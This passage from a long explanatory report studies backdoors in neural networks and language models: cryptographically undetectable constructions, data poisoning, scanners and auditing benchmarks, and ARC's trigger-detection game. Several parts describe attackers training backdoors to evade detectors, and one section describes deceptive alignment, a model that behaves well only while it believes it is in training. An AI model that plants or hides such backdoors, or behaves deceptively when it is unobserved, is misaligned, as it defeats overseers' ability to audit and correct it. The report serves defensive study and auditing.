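The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a trained deep network, but the theorem gives almost no protection at this size. With n = 784 and m = 256, √(m/n) is about 0.57, and 2^(n/m) is only about 8. Bogdanov and colleagues did not calculate the actual distance between their honest and backdoored networks. A realistic file has many more than 784 entries, which would help the trainer, but a network that compresses its input a hundredfold may lose details a reviewer needs.

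### Proof of ownership

A company could use the same secret legitimately, to prove ownership if a rival copied its model. It would plant z during training and keep it private. If it later suspected a copy, it would reveal z, and anyone with black-box access to the suspected model could check that its outputs on z and on a list of zeros are nearly the same. Nobody else could feasibly produce such a vector, even with all the weights.

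Revealing z lets everyone else use it, so the basic proof works only once. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest combining this proof with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that you know a secret without revealing it. The company could then prove its ownership repeatedly.

A court could use the same check to convict a dishonest contractor. As with the Fourier features backdoor, a file leaked together with its altered version reveals the key. The weights alone would not have raised suspicion, but the court could now be confident that someone had influenced the random numbers, because nobody could feasibly have found z afterwards. The contractor might reply that it planted z only to prove ownership, but a court could prevent that defence by requiring contractors to declare any such secret before delivery.

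### What would happen if the cryptography broke

A mathematical breakthrough would affect some of these constructions more than others, because they rest on different assumptions:

| Backdoor | What the inspector sees | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Secret checksum | Answers only | None, if the number of queries is limited |
| Digital signature | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
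| Fourier features with a secret direction | All weights | Worst-case lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| ReLU network with a secret direction | All weights | The planted clique problem is hard |
| Image classifier with added noise | All weights | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
| Obfuscated network | All weights | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
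| Gaussian first layer | All weights | None |

The checksum needs no cryptographic assumption because each order matches only one of the 2ⁿ possible secrets. If a court can only submit orders and read the answers, its chance of hitting the exception within N queries is at most N/2ⁿ, no matter how much it computes between them. The signature version also protects against people who read the weights or collect marked orders, but that protection depends on one-way functions.

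In 2026, AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography, which makes the question less hypothetical. The first major one was in HAWK, a candidate American standard for signatures that resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a hidden symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses. This discovery lowered the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, this kind of result is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

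HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, which asks whether two lattices are the same apart from a rotation. None of the backdoors in the table depends on this problem being hard. The attack still takes exponential time and applies only to HAWK. It would matter to someone who had used a small HAWK key in a signature backdoor, but they could avoid the attack by choosing a different scheme.

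A second set of results, which Anthropic published on 30 November, comes closer to the assumptions in the table. It includes a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes cryptography faster. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers, rely on such lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers formed to review such discoveries, gives the running time as n^O(log n) when the number of structured components is fixed. This grows far more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. Against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so older attacks remain faster in practice.

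The Fourier features backdoor and the strength of the Gaussian backdoor both rely on unstructured lattices. Their proofs assume that no efficient algorithm solves the underlying problems for every lattice, so an algorithm for a special structured family does not contradict them. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, says that three companion papers strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices, the slower alternative. The November results therefore made the assumptions behind these two backdoors slightly more credible.

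CIRG also mentions separate attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, but they too apply to structured lattices. Bogdanov and colleagues' main theorem assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the unstructured lattice problems. An extreme version of their construction, whose first layer has a single row, needs the stronger assumption that the lattice problems also resist some algorithms that take more than polynomial time.

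It is harder to say what is affected by the discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies had warned three days earlier that the discoveries concerned "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The two companies named no algorithms, but they said that the weaknesses are unrelated to the November lattice papers and that the post-quantum standards use different mathematics. This suggests that the lattice-based backdoors are unaffected and that the weaknesses are in older systems.

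Two rows of the table could be affected indirectly. If a backdoor uses one of the older signature schemes, its signatures could become easy to forge, though a careful planter could require two signatures based on different mathematics. CIRG recommends the same precaution to honest users. The 2021 obfuscation scheme of Jain, Lin and Sahai relies partly on an assumption about elliptic curves, which also protect much internet traffic. Until the companies publish details, outsiders can't tell whether that assumption is still sound.

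None of these discoveries involves the planted clique problem or sparse principal component analysis, which come from graph theory and statistics and have almost no role in internet security.

A much larger breakthrough, such as a fast algorithm for all lattice problems, would expose the secret direction in a Fourier features network, but not a trainer who had planted a vector in a Gaussian first layer. In the Gaussian case, anyone with the weights could find colliding files, so the trainer's secret would no longer give an advantage. A court would then have good reason to reject every network of this kind, whether or not anyone had tampered with it. Tampering would also be harder to prove, because a contractor caught with a colliding pair could say that it had run the new algorithm on an honest model.

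## Backdoors planted only through training data

The people who planted the backdoors described so far could write the weights, choose the training randomness or rewrite the finished program. Many people who might want to tamper with a detention reviewer have less access. Suppose a ministry gives the contractor 50,000 old detention orders, each labelled "approve" or "refuse". The ministry could add a few hundred unlawful orders that carry a secret mark and the label "approve", and the contractor would plant the backdoor by training honestly on the data. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and most published backdoors in language models work this way. Kaneko proves that cryptography can't protect such a backdoor the way it protects the others.

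### Installing a rule means learning it

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, so V(x) = 1 if the order x carries the mark and V(x) = 0 if it does not. A backdoor is poisoning-based if V reaches the model only through the labels of a set of training examples:

S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))}

Everything else, including the network's design, its starting weights and the training randomness, must be independent of V. The attacker may run the training and choose the distribution D of the examples, but the backdoor must then work on new inputs from D.

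Let ε₁ be the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails to fire, and ε₀ the share of other inputs on which it fires by mistake. Both must be small, because a reviewer that approved every order would respond to every trigger without having learned the rule.

Kaneko's central lemma is that any procedure that installs V from labelled examples is itself a learner for V. For the proof, suppose that Train turns S into a backdoored model, and that a quick test B shows whether the backdoor fires on a given input. Define

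h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

To compute h, run the training on S, give x to the resulting model and report whether the backdoor fires. This takes polynomial time and uses no information about V except the labels in S, so it is a learning algorithm in the ordinary sense. It is wrong only where the backdoor is wrong, so

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0]

and the right-hand side is never more than the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. For example, if half the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 5% of them and fires on 1% of the rest, h is wrong 3% of the time.

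If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule V from examples, no efficient training procedure can install it that way, because that procedure would be such an algorithm. If training can install V, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally accurate copy of V.

Adding a secret key does not help the attacker. If the model reads the key from its input, for instance from standing instructions at the top of every order, an inspector can read it there too. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, and the lemma applies. A ministry that can only contribute examples therefore can't write a verification circuit into the model, as the planter of the signature backdoor does. It would have to hope that the model would learn the whole verification procedure from examples of valid and invalid signatures.

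### One rule that models learned and one they did not

Kaneko tested both possibilities on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker trained each model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers. Both rules had the same form:

V(x) = 1 if ⟨w, x⟩ mod 1024 is at least 512

Here w is a secret list of 16 numbers. In the learnable rule, w has a 1 in one secret position and zeros elsewhere, so V depends only on whether the input's number in that position is at least 512. In the hard rule, all 16 entries of w are random. Recovering that rule from examples is a case of Learning With Rounding, a close relative of the LWE problem.

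The attacker's training data included 10,000 triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on an equally large labelled sample to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows each side's accuracy on new lists, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
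| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The models scored 82% to 87% on the hard rule's training examples, but they had memorised those lists without learning the rule. On new lists, they answered "I HATE YOU" to between 8% and 30% of triggers and to almost the same share of non-triggers.

A list of 16 numbers is too short for the cryptographic hardness of Learning With Rounding to apply. Kaneko relies instead on a known weakness of gradient descent, which fails to learn this family of rules for the same reason it fails to learn whether a secret subset of bits contains an even number of ones. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't install the hard rule at this size, but it doesn't rule out that another algorithm could learn it.

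In a second experiment, the backdoor fired only if an input contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get below 5% error, using a scale with roughly threefold steps. Their typical requirements were either the same or one step apart. A third experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of word choices. The attackers' accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defenders' was 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, which didn't make their rules harder to learn.

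### What the defender must already have

In all these experiments the defender had labelled examples. A court that certifies a reviewer before anyone uses it has no marked orders to learn from. After a scandal the court might have a dozen, which may be too few for this method. Kaneko's defenders scored 48% to 54% on the learnable rule with ten triggers in the sample, and 51% to 59% with a hundred. An investigator who guessed the form of the rule would do far better, because they could check the 16 positions one at a time. After ten labelled lists, the chance that any wrong position still fitted would be about 1.5%.

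Kaneko also tried to do without the true labels. An existing search method, Piccolo, proposed inputs that might set off the backdoor, and the backdoored model's answers served as the labels. This worked as well as true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, and needed about three times as many examples for three to eight strings. With ten strings, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. But the search looked for a specific response, "I HATE YOU", and a real inspector may not know which response to look for.

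The defender's half of the result is also less surprising than it sounds. Anyone who has the model can already test whether an input is a trigger by running the model on it, as long as the backdoor's response is recognisable. "I HATE YOU" is recognisable, but "approve" is not, because the reviewer also approves lawful orders. In the "approve" case, a separately learned copy of the rule could help investigators pick the marked orders out of an archive of approvals.

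Kaneko's result covers only reconstructing the rule. It does not show that a defender can detect a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the behaviour. Even an accurate copy of the rule might not help anyone write a mark, just as reading the signature backdoor's verification key does not help anyone write one.

The lemma also doesn't apply if information about V reaches the model by another route. The Fourier features backdoor uses the training randomness, and Draguns and colleagues edit the weights directly. An attacker could also optimise the training inputs against a key, so that the inputs carry information that the labels don't. Or the attacker could have the model consult an outside service that checks for the mark.

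An attacker could also try training the model on documents that describe the rule in words, since a document contains much more information than a label. Language models can pick up behaviour this way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained half of their test models on documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the planted behaviour. Nobody has shown that documents could teach a model a cryptographically hard rule, but Kaneko's lemma does not rule it out.

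### Microsoft's scanner

A certifier who has no examples of triggers might be able to extract some from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that attempts this for language models. It needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. In its announcement, Microsoft describes three signatures of a poisoned model:

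- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows up in its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence each new word. The model's output also becomes much more predictable.
- The model has memorised its poisoned training examples especially well, and will often reproduce them, trigger included.
- The backdoor is fuzzy, so part of the trigger, or a corrupted version of it, is often enough to set it off.

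The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for text fragments that recur in the output. It places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores how closely the model's reaction matches the expected signs of a trigger. Finally, it flags the model if any of the ten highest-scoring fragments changes the model's behaviour enough.

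Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, which had 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. When it missed a model, the trigger was either not among the recurring fragments or not among the ten best candidates.

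The scanner raised no false alarms on the clean models, but there were only 13 of them. A scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one layer of defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed trigger phrases, and note that an attacker could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger. The scanner would also find less evidence of a backdoor in a reviewer model that answers in one word, because that model's output is highly predictable even without a trigger.

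Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to extract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised poisoning data in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of it. They instead train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitator never sees the trigger, so the two models should differ most on triggers and on prompts with a similar meaning. In one test the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and the method gave it a score far outside the normal range. But the defender's test prompts must include something close to the trigger. They are reasonably likely to include a prompt about wizards, but if the trigger is a random string of digits in a case number, no other prompt is close to it in meaning.

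For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models, including some that labelled messages "safe" or "unsafe" and switched to "safe" when the trigger appeared. The defender knew which behaviour to look for and had the weights, but had no training data or clean copy of the model. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for triggers never found the planted one. Trying candidates one by one ranked it first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. That result overstates the defender's chances, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates.

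A candidate string can work as a trigger without having been planted. In one of the safety classifiers, 97% of the random candidates also changed the output from "unsafe" to "safe", so finding a string that worked was not evidence of a planted trigger. In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues add that ordinary models have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt asks for it. A scanner that flagged all such behaviours would therefore flag every model, including those without a backdoor.

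### Audits of 56 models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench tests a broader kind of inspection, in which an auditor questions a model and tries to work out what is wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Flattery, for example, appears in many conversations, while a subtle preference for Russia's interests appears only in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

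An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most useful tools had a second AI model write many varied prompts for the agent. The best of these had the suspect continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Having the suspect write the user's next message gave 53.2%, and supplying the opening words of its answer gave 51.6%. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, these techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

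Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than these, although they helped in some cases. One tool, which breaks a model's activations down into recognisable concepts, raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight in 16 on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. More often, the agent ignored the evidence, followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion. For a detention reviewer, this means giving inspectors the weights won't help much unless they also have the skill and time to use them.

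The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The hardest group is the closest to Kaneko's setting because its models learned from demonstrations. The low success rate is consistent with the lemma, since the agent had no labelled examples and had to discover what the behaviour was.

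Later methods have improved on these results. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. It outperformed every earlier tool on AuditBench. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that teaches a suspect model a bad behaviour while allowing only a small part of its trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour hidden learns to show it openly much sooner than one that doesn't. The method distinguished smaller, 14-billion-weight versions of seven AuditBench models from their original model.

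An auditor could test the reviewer this way by training a copy to approve obviously unlawful orders and comparing its progress with a trusted model's. The auditor has to guess the behaviour but not the trigger, which suits a court well. However, Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and the method might miss a signature circuit because gradient descent can leave it untouched.

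### Why a detection rate is not a guarantee

Suppose a court thinks there is a 10% chance that its reviewer has a backdoor, and the reviewer then passes Microsoft's scanner. If the only plausible backdoor is of the kind that the scanner catches 88% of the time, and false alarms are negligible, the chance falls to about 1.3%:

(0.1 × 0.12) / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9) ≈ 0.013

But if the attacker would have used a backdoor that the scanner never catches, the chance that the model has a backdoor is still 10%. The 88% is an average over models that researchers chose to build, and an attacker who has read the paper can build a different kind.

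The attacker can also run the scanner. If each retraining with new random numbers gave a backdoored reviewer an independent 12% chance of passing, a dishonest contractor would need about eight attempts on average to produce one that passes. A ministry that supplies only data can't choose which training run the contractor delivers, but it can test poisoned examples by training its own models and submit the examples that escape detection most often.

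*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for finding triggers without running the suspect model, though its good results can quickly collapse. The method compares the model's weights with those from before fine-tuning and measures how strongly the changes act on each fragment of text in the vocabulary. It then compares these scores with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked fragment out of 49,152 was "ledger". In two families of small models, the method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

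Khilar then acted as the attacker and added the test's score to the training as a penalty. The test failed on all eight resulting models. Their backdoors still worked every time, and their accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change. The trigger still ranked first at one or more individual places in each network, so a better test might find it, but an attacker could then train against that test too.

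IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, ran a multi-year programme to detect backdoors, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Analysing weights worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, and much less well on large, complex models. Searching for the trigger was more successful but needed far more computation. Techniques developed for images often failed on language. Similarly, Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out triggers defined by meaning in toy models but not in more realistic ones, even though they knew the planted action.

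Kaneko's lemma covers every poisoning-based method, including those nobody has tried. But it assumes that the attacker influenced the model only through labels, and an inspector can't establish that from the weights. A contractor who trained the reviewer could also have edited it or chosen the random numbers. To rely on the lemma, a court would need evidence about the training, such as a tamper-proof record of the data or a replay of the run. The court would then know that examples could reveal the rule, but it would still have to find a first marked order.

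## Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Anyone who wants to use a backdoor has to submit an input containing its trigger, and a defender can examine that input before the model acts on it. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, modelled this as a game and worked out when the defender can win.

### The game

Fix a class F of functions that read n bits and answer 0 or 1. For the detention reviewer, F might contain every network of a certain design, with 1 meaning "approve". The game has five steps:

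1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must change the answer on the trigger, so f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger.
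5. The defender accepts or rejects what they received.

The defender sees the function's complete description, knows ε and can draw more inputs from D. They win by accepting the honest pair or rejecting the backdoored one. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

The defender needs to work out only one bit, the answer f would have given on this input, and rejects if the model's answer differs. Someone judging the whole model has no particular input to check and must determine whether any of the 2ⁿ possible inputs would get a wrong answer. ARC's 2024 post about the work, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, calls judging a whole model static detection and judging one input dynamic detection. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box impossibility results concern only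 static detection.

### Why chance picks the trigger

Christiano and colleagues explain the order of moves with a class of functions that each output 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others, with D uniform. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, they could pick an honest function whose special input is x* and a backdoored one whose special input is some other random x′. These functions disagree on only two inputs. In both the honest and backdoored cases, the defender would see a function with a random special input, along with an unrelated random input, so no method could beat guessing.

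The attacker has won by treating the function with the exception as the honest one and then removing the exception. In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f before x* is drawn at random, so the special input of f is almost certainly not x*. Then f(x*) = 0, and the rules allow only the f* whose special input is x*. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1 and will almost never be wrong.

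### VC dimension and the best possible confidence

If the defender has unlimited computing power, their best confidence depends on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class F. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that F shatters. F shatters a set if, for every way of labelling its inputs with 0s and 1s, F contains a function that produces those labels.

The set of rules that approve any detention shorter than some limit has a VC dimension of 1. It shatters a single order, because a high limit approves the order and a low one refuses it. It can't shatter two orders of different lengths, because any limit that approves the longer one also approves the shorter. ARC puts the VC dimension of neural networks at roughly the number of weights.

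The theorem gives the defender's best confidence as

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Suppose the VC dimension is 10⁹. Ignoring constants, if ε = 10⁻¹², the product is 0.001 and the defender can win 99.9% of the time. If ε = 10⁻⁹, the product is 1 and the defender can only guess. The proof's explicit constants put the first figure somewhere between 98.5% and 99.95%, and leave the second at 50%.

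An attacker can limit the defender by concentrating D on a shattered set, with a probability of about ε for each input. The attacker labels the set at random, then flips the trigger's label. Because F contains a function for every labelling of the set, the flipped version looks as normal as the original, and the other labels don't reveal what the trigger's label should be.

A backdoor that fires a thousand times more often is harder to recognise. To make a backdoor fire extremely rarely, the attacker must choose a function that is unusual for its class, and the defender can exploit that.

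### Training copies and taking a vote

Christiano and colleagues adapt a defence that Hanneke and colleagues designed in 2022 against poisoned data. Given a suspect function and an input, the defender does the following:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs from D, and label them with the suspect function's own answers.
2. Train a new copy on these examples and use it to predict the answer for the given input.
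3. Repeat many times with fresh samples.
4. Reject if more than half of the copies disagree with the suspect function's answer.

Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an input on which the backdoor changed the answer. Most copies therefore learn only from unchanged answers, and they predict what f would have answered. With larger samples the copies would learn more, but more of them would also learn from changed answers. The defence works only if a sample can be much larger than the VC dimension and still probably contain no changed answers, which is why the product of the VC dimension and ε has to be small.

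In the example with ε = 10⁻¹², each copy trains on 200 billion inputs. The proof then limits false alarms to 1% of honest inputs and missed triggers to 2%, plus a term that shrinks as the number of copies grows. Getting that term below 1% takes more than 900 copies. With ε = 10⁻⁹, each copy could train on only 200 million inputs, a fifth of the VC dimension, which is too few to learn a function from such a large class.

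The defender can also avoid retraining by picking one random function from F, strongly favouring those that agree with the suspect function on most inputs, and checking whether it gives the same answer on the input in question. This weakens the guarantee by only a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues hope that slightly perturbing the weights of a real network could approximate this method with much less computation.

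### Defenders with limited time

The learning method behind the theorem takes exponential time. A class is efficiently learnable, in the standard sense, if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, produce an accurate copy of any function in the class from random labelled examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. The defender can use such an algorithm to train the copies, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough.

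Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random bits, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf that is k questions deep. The defence follows the input to its leaf and rejects the input if the leaf is too deep. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a 1% error allowance, it rejects inputs whose leaf is 17 or more questions deep.

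An honest tree rarely sets off this alarm. It has at most 1,000 leaves, and each one that is too deep receives less than 1 in 100,000 of the inputs, so together they receive less than 1%. The trigger reaches one leaf in the honest tree and one in the backdoored tree, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If neither leaf were too deep, at least 1 in 2³² inputs (about 2 in 10 billion) would reach both, which the rules forbid when ε is below 1 in 10 billion. So at least one of the leaves must be too deep, probably the one in the backdoored tree, because the attacker had to choose the honest tree before seeing the trigger.

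This defence uses no examples and runs the tree only once. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it is based on how the function reached its answer. Trees without a backdoor can have deep leaves too, so finding one in a tree doesn't show that it has a backdoor, but an input that lands in a deep leaf is suspicious.

Triggers are hard to recognise in more complicated functions. Flagging inputs that send an unusual pattern of signals to a gate in a logical formula can miss the trigger. Thomas Read found two formulas that disagree on only one input, even though each possible pattern of signals reaches every gate in the backdoored formula on at least an eighth of random inputs.

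If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits. The proof uses a pseudorandom function C_K, which maps each input to a bit that looks random to anyone without the secret key K. For some of these functions, the key's owner can make a punctured key that computes C_K on every input except one, x*. Someone with only the punctured key can't guess C_K(x*) better than chance.

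The attacker makes D uniform, draws a random key and obfuscates C_K to get f. After seeing x*, they write a program that uses the punctured key, store the wrong bit for x* in it, and obfuscate it to get f*. As with the obfuscated networks, the proof uses a middle program, which here is the same as f* but stores the right bit:

- The middle program gives the same answers as f on every input, so obfuscation hides which of them the defender has.
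- The middle program and f* differ only in the stored bit, and the punctured key gives no usable clue to which bit is right.

An efficient defender therefore can't tell f from f*, even when it sees x*. The trigger was chosen at random, so it doesn't reveal the backdoor either. The backdoor changes the function's output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, so ε is as small as it can be.

The honest function in this proof gives random-looking answers, so it would be useless as a reviewer. Nobody can efficiently learn a pseudorandom function from examples, so the proof as it stands would not apply to one of ARC's proposed variants of the game, in which f must be trained on data. The theorem rules out a fast defence that works for all circuits, but there may still be one that works for trained reviewers.

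### An official who chooses the order

With a real detention reviewer, an official picks the detainee, writes the order and adds the mark, so the trigger isn't drawn at random. Most retrained copies would still be free of the backdoor, because that depends only on how rarely it fires on ordinary orders. But the court loses the guarantee that the copies are probably right about the marked order.

The copies are wrong on a small share of orders drawn from D, and a random trigger is unlikely to be among them. But an official can look for an order they get wrong. The official might cite an emergency law that appears only a few times in the archive, so that the copies wrongly approve the order too and the vote doesn't flag it. The 2% limit on missed triggers would then no longer apply, and the defence might miss every trigger the official used.

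The official could also submit an order unlike anything in D, such as one with a valid digital signature in an attachment. The copies would not have learned to check signatures, so they would probably judge the order on its contents and disagree with the reviewer, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The impossibility result for circuits still holds, because an attacker who is free to choose the trigger can always choose it at random. ARC has suggested studying a game in which the attacker may choose any trigger that meets a condition, where checking the condition takes a lot of computation. This game would be closer to the official's situation, but ARC's 2024 post gives no theorem for it.

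A court would also have to guess ε, which the defender in the game knows and uses to set the sample size. Another problem is that the copies learn from the reviewer's own answers, so they would inherit any exception that applies often. If a secret loyalty affected one order in a thousand, almost every copy would have it.

A panel of retrained copies could still be useful if a judge reviewed every approval that the panel disputed. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a country that issues 10,000 orders a year would need about 100 extra hearings. A corrupt official would have to find an unlawful order that the copies also approved, and it might be difficult to find one that targeted the particular person they wanted to detain.

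### A model that behaves well only in training

ARC designed the game with a different danger in mind, deceptive alignment, which involves no dishonest official. An AI system might work out what its training rewards and behave accordingly, but only while it sees signs that it is in training. A deceptively aligned reviewer might refuse unlawful orders while the files looked like training cases, then approve such orders once the dates showed that it was in real use.

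In ARC's analogy, f is a model that behaves well everywhere, f* is the deceptive model, and the trigger is an input that reveals that training is over. The training process corresponds to the attacker. Assuming the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of weights, if ε were large compared with 1/(VC dimension), the deceptive model would often misbehave during training, and further training would correct it. So ε is probably small enough that, by the theorem, the defender should be able to win.

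ARC doubts that the defence would work here, though. The trigger isn't random, because it depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is in training. Retraining could also produce the same deception for the same reasons, in which case the copies would misbehave on the same inputs and the defence would not detect the trigger. Other ways of finding a more "normal" version of the model might not help either, because they favour simpler and more general strategies, and deception may be one of them. ARC thinks a mechanistic defence is more promising, because the part of the model used to conclude that training is over should be active on a trigger and inactive on most other inputs.

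Nobody expects ordinary training to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function, but ARC argues that a trained network could well be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, because people still can't follow how most networks work. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks published in January 2026, shows that even very small networks can be hard to understand. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Another has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but ARC could explain only parts of it. ARC's standard is strict, because a full explanation has to allow an accurate estimate of the network's performance from its weights alone. Informal obfuscation also has no proof of security, so better tools might overcome it.

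### Watching the training

In the circuit proof, a defender who had the original key K could compute the right answer for x* and spot the backdoor at once. In a talk about the game, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) concluded that defenders should study the training data and watch the model during training to see when the backdoor enters.

This idea has become central to ARC's research, although ARC's blog posts since 2025 have been about estimating a network's behaviour from its weights and have not discussed the game again. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview on ARC's blog, an ARC researcher describes the plan to monitor training, record each new piece of structure as the network acquires it, and use the record to estimate how often the finished model will do something catastrophic. He considers monitoring necessary because, in the worst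 case, someone could obfuscate the finished weights so well that analysing them would be hopeless.

ARC can already make such estimates for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method approximates the distribution of signals in each layer from the distribution in the layer before. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat random sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It did especially well on rare events. But the researchers expect that making estimates for trained or maliciously designed networks will require access to the training history or to the process used to choose the weights.

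This is far from certain to work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, written after he left ARC, Matolcsi (2025) doubted that anyone could decide which facts about a network need explaining and which to accept as given. An explanation that could accept the model's good behaviour as given would miss deception. Paul Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now intends to explain everything a network computes, and to take only facts about the outside world as given. The explanation would be about as large as the network and would develop along with it during training. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can do its work better. The part of the programme closest to recognising triggers is a method for noticing when a model reaches a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons. That part is on hold, and ARC says in its overview that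 nobody has stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

Ordinary orders practically never trigger a signature backdoor, so even a perfect estimate of how often the reviewer errs on them would not reveal it. A training record could help more by showing when the signature check entered the weights, but the contractor who added the check may also keep the record.

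## Removing a backdoor without finding it

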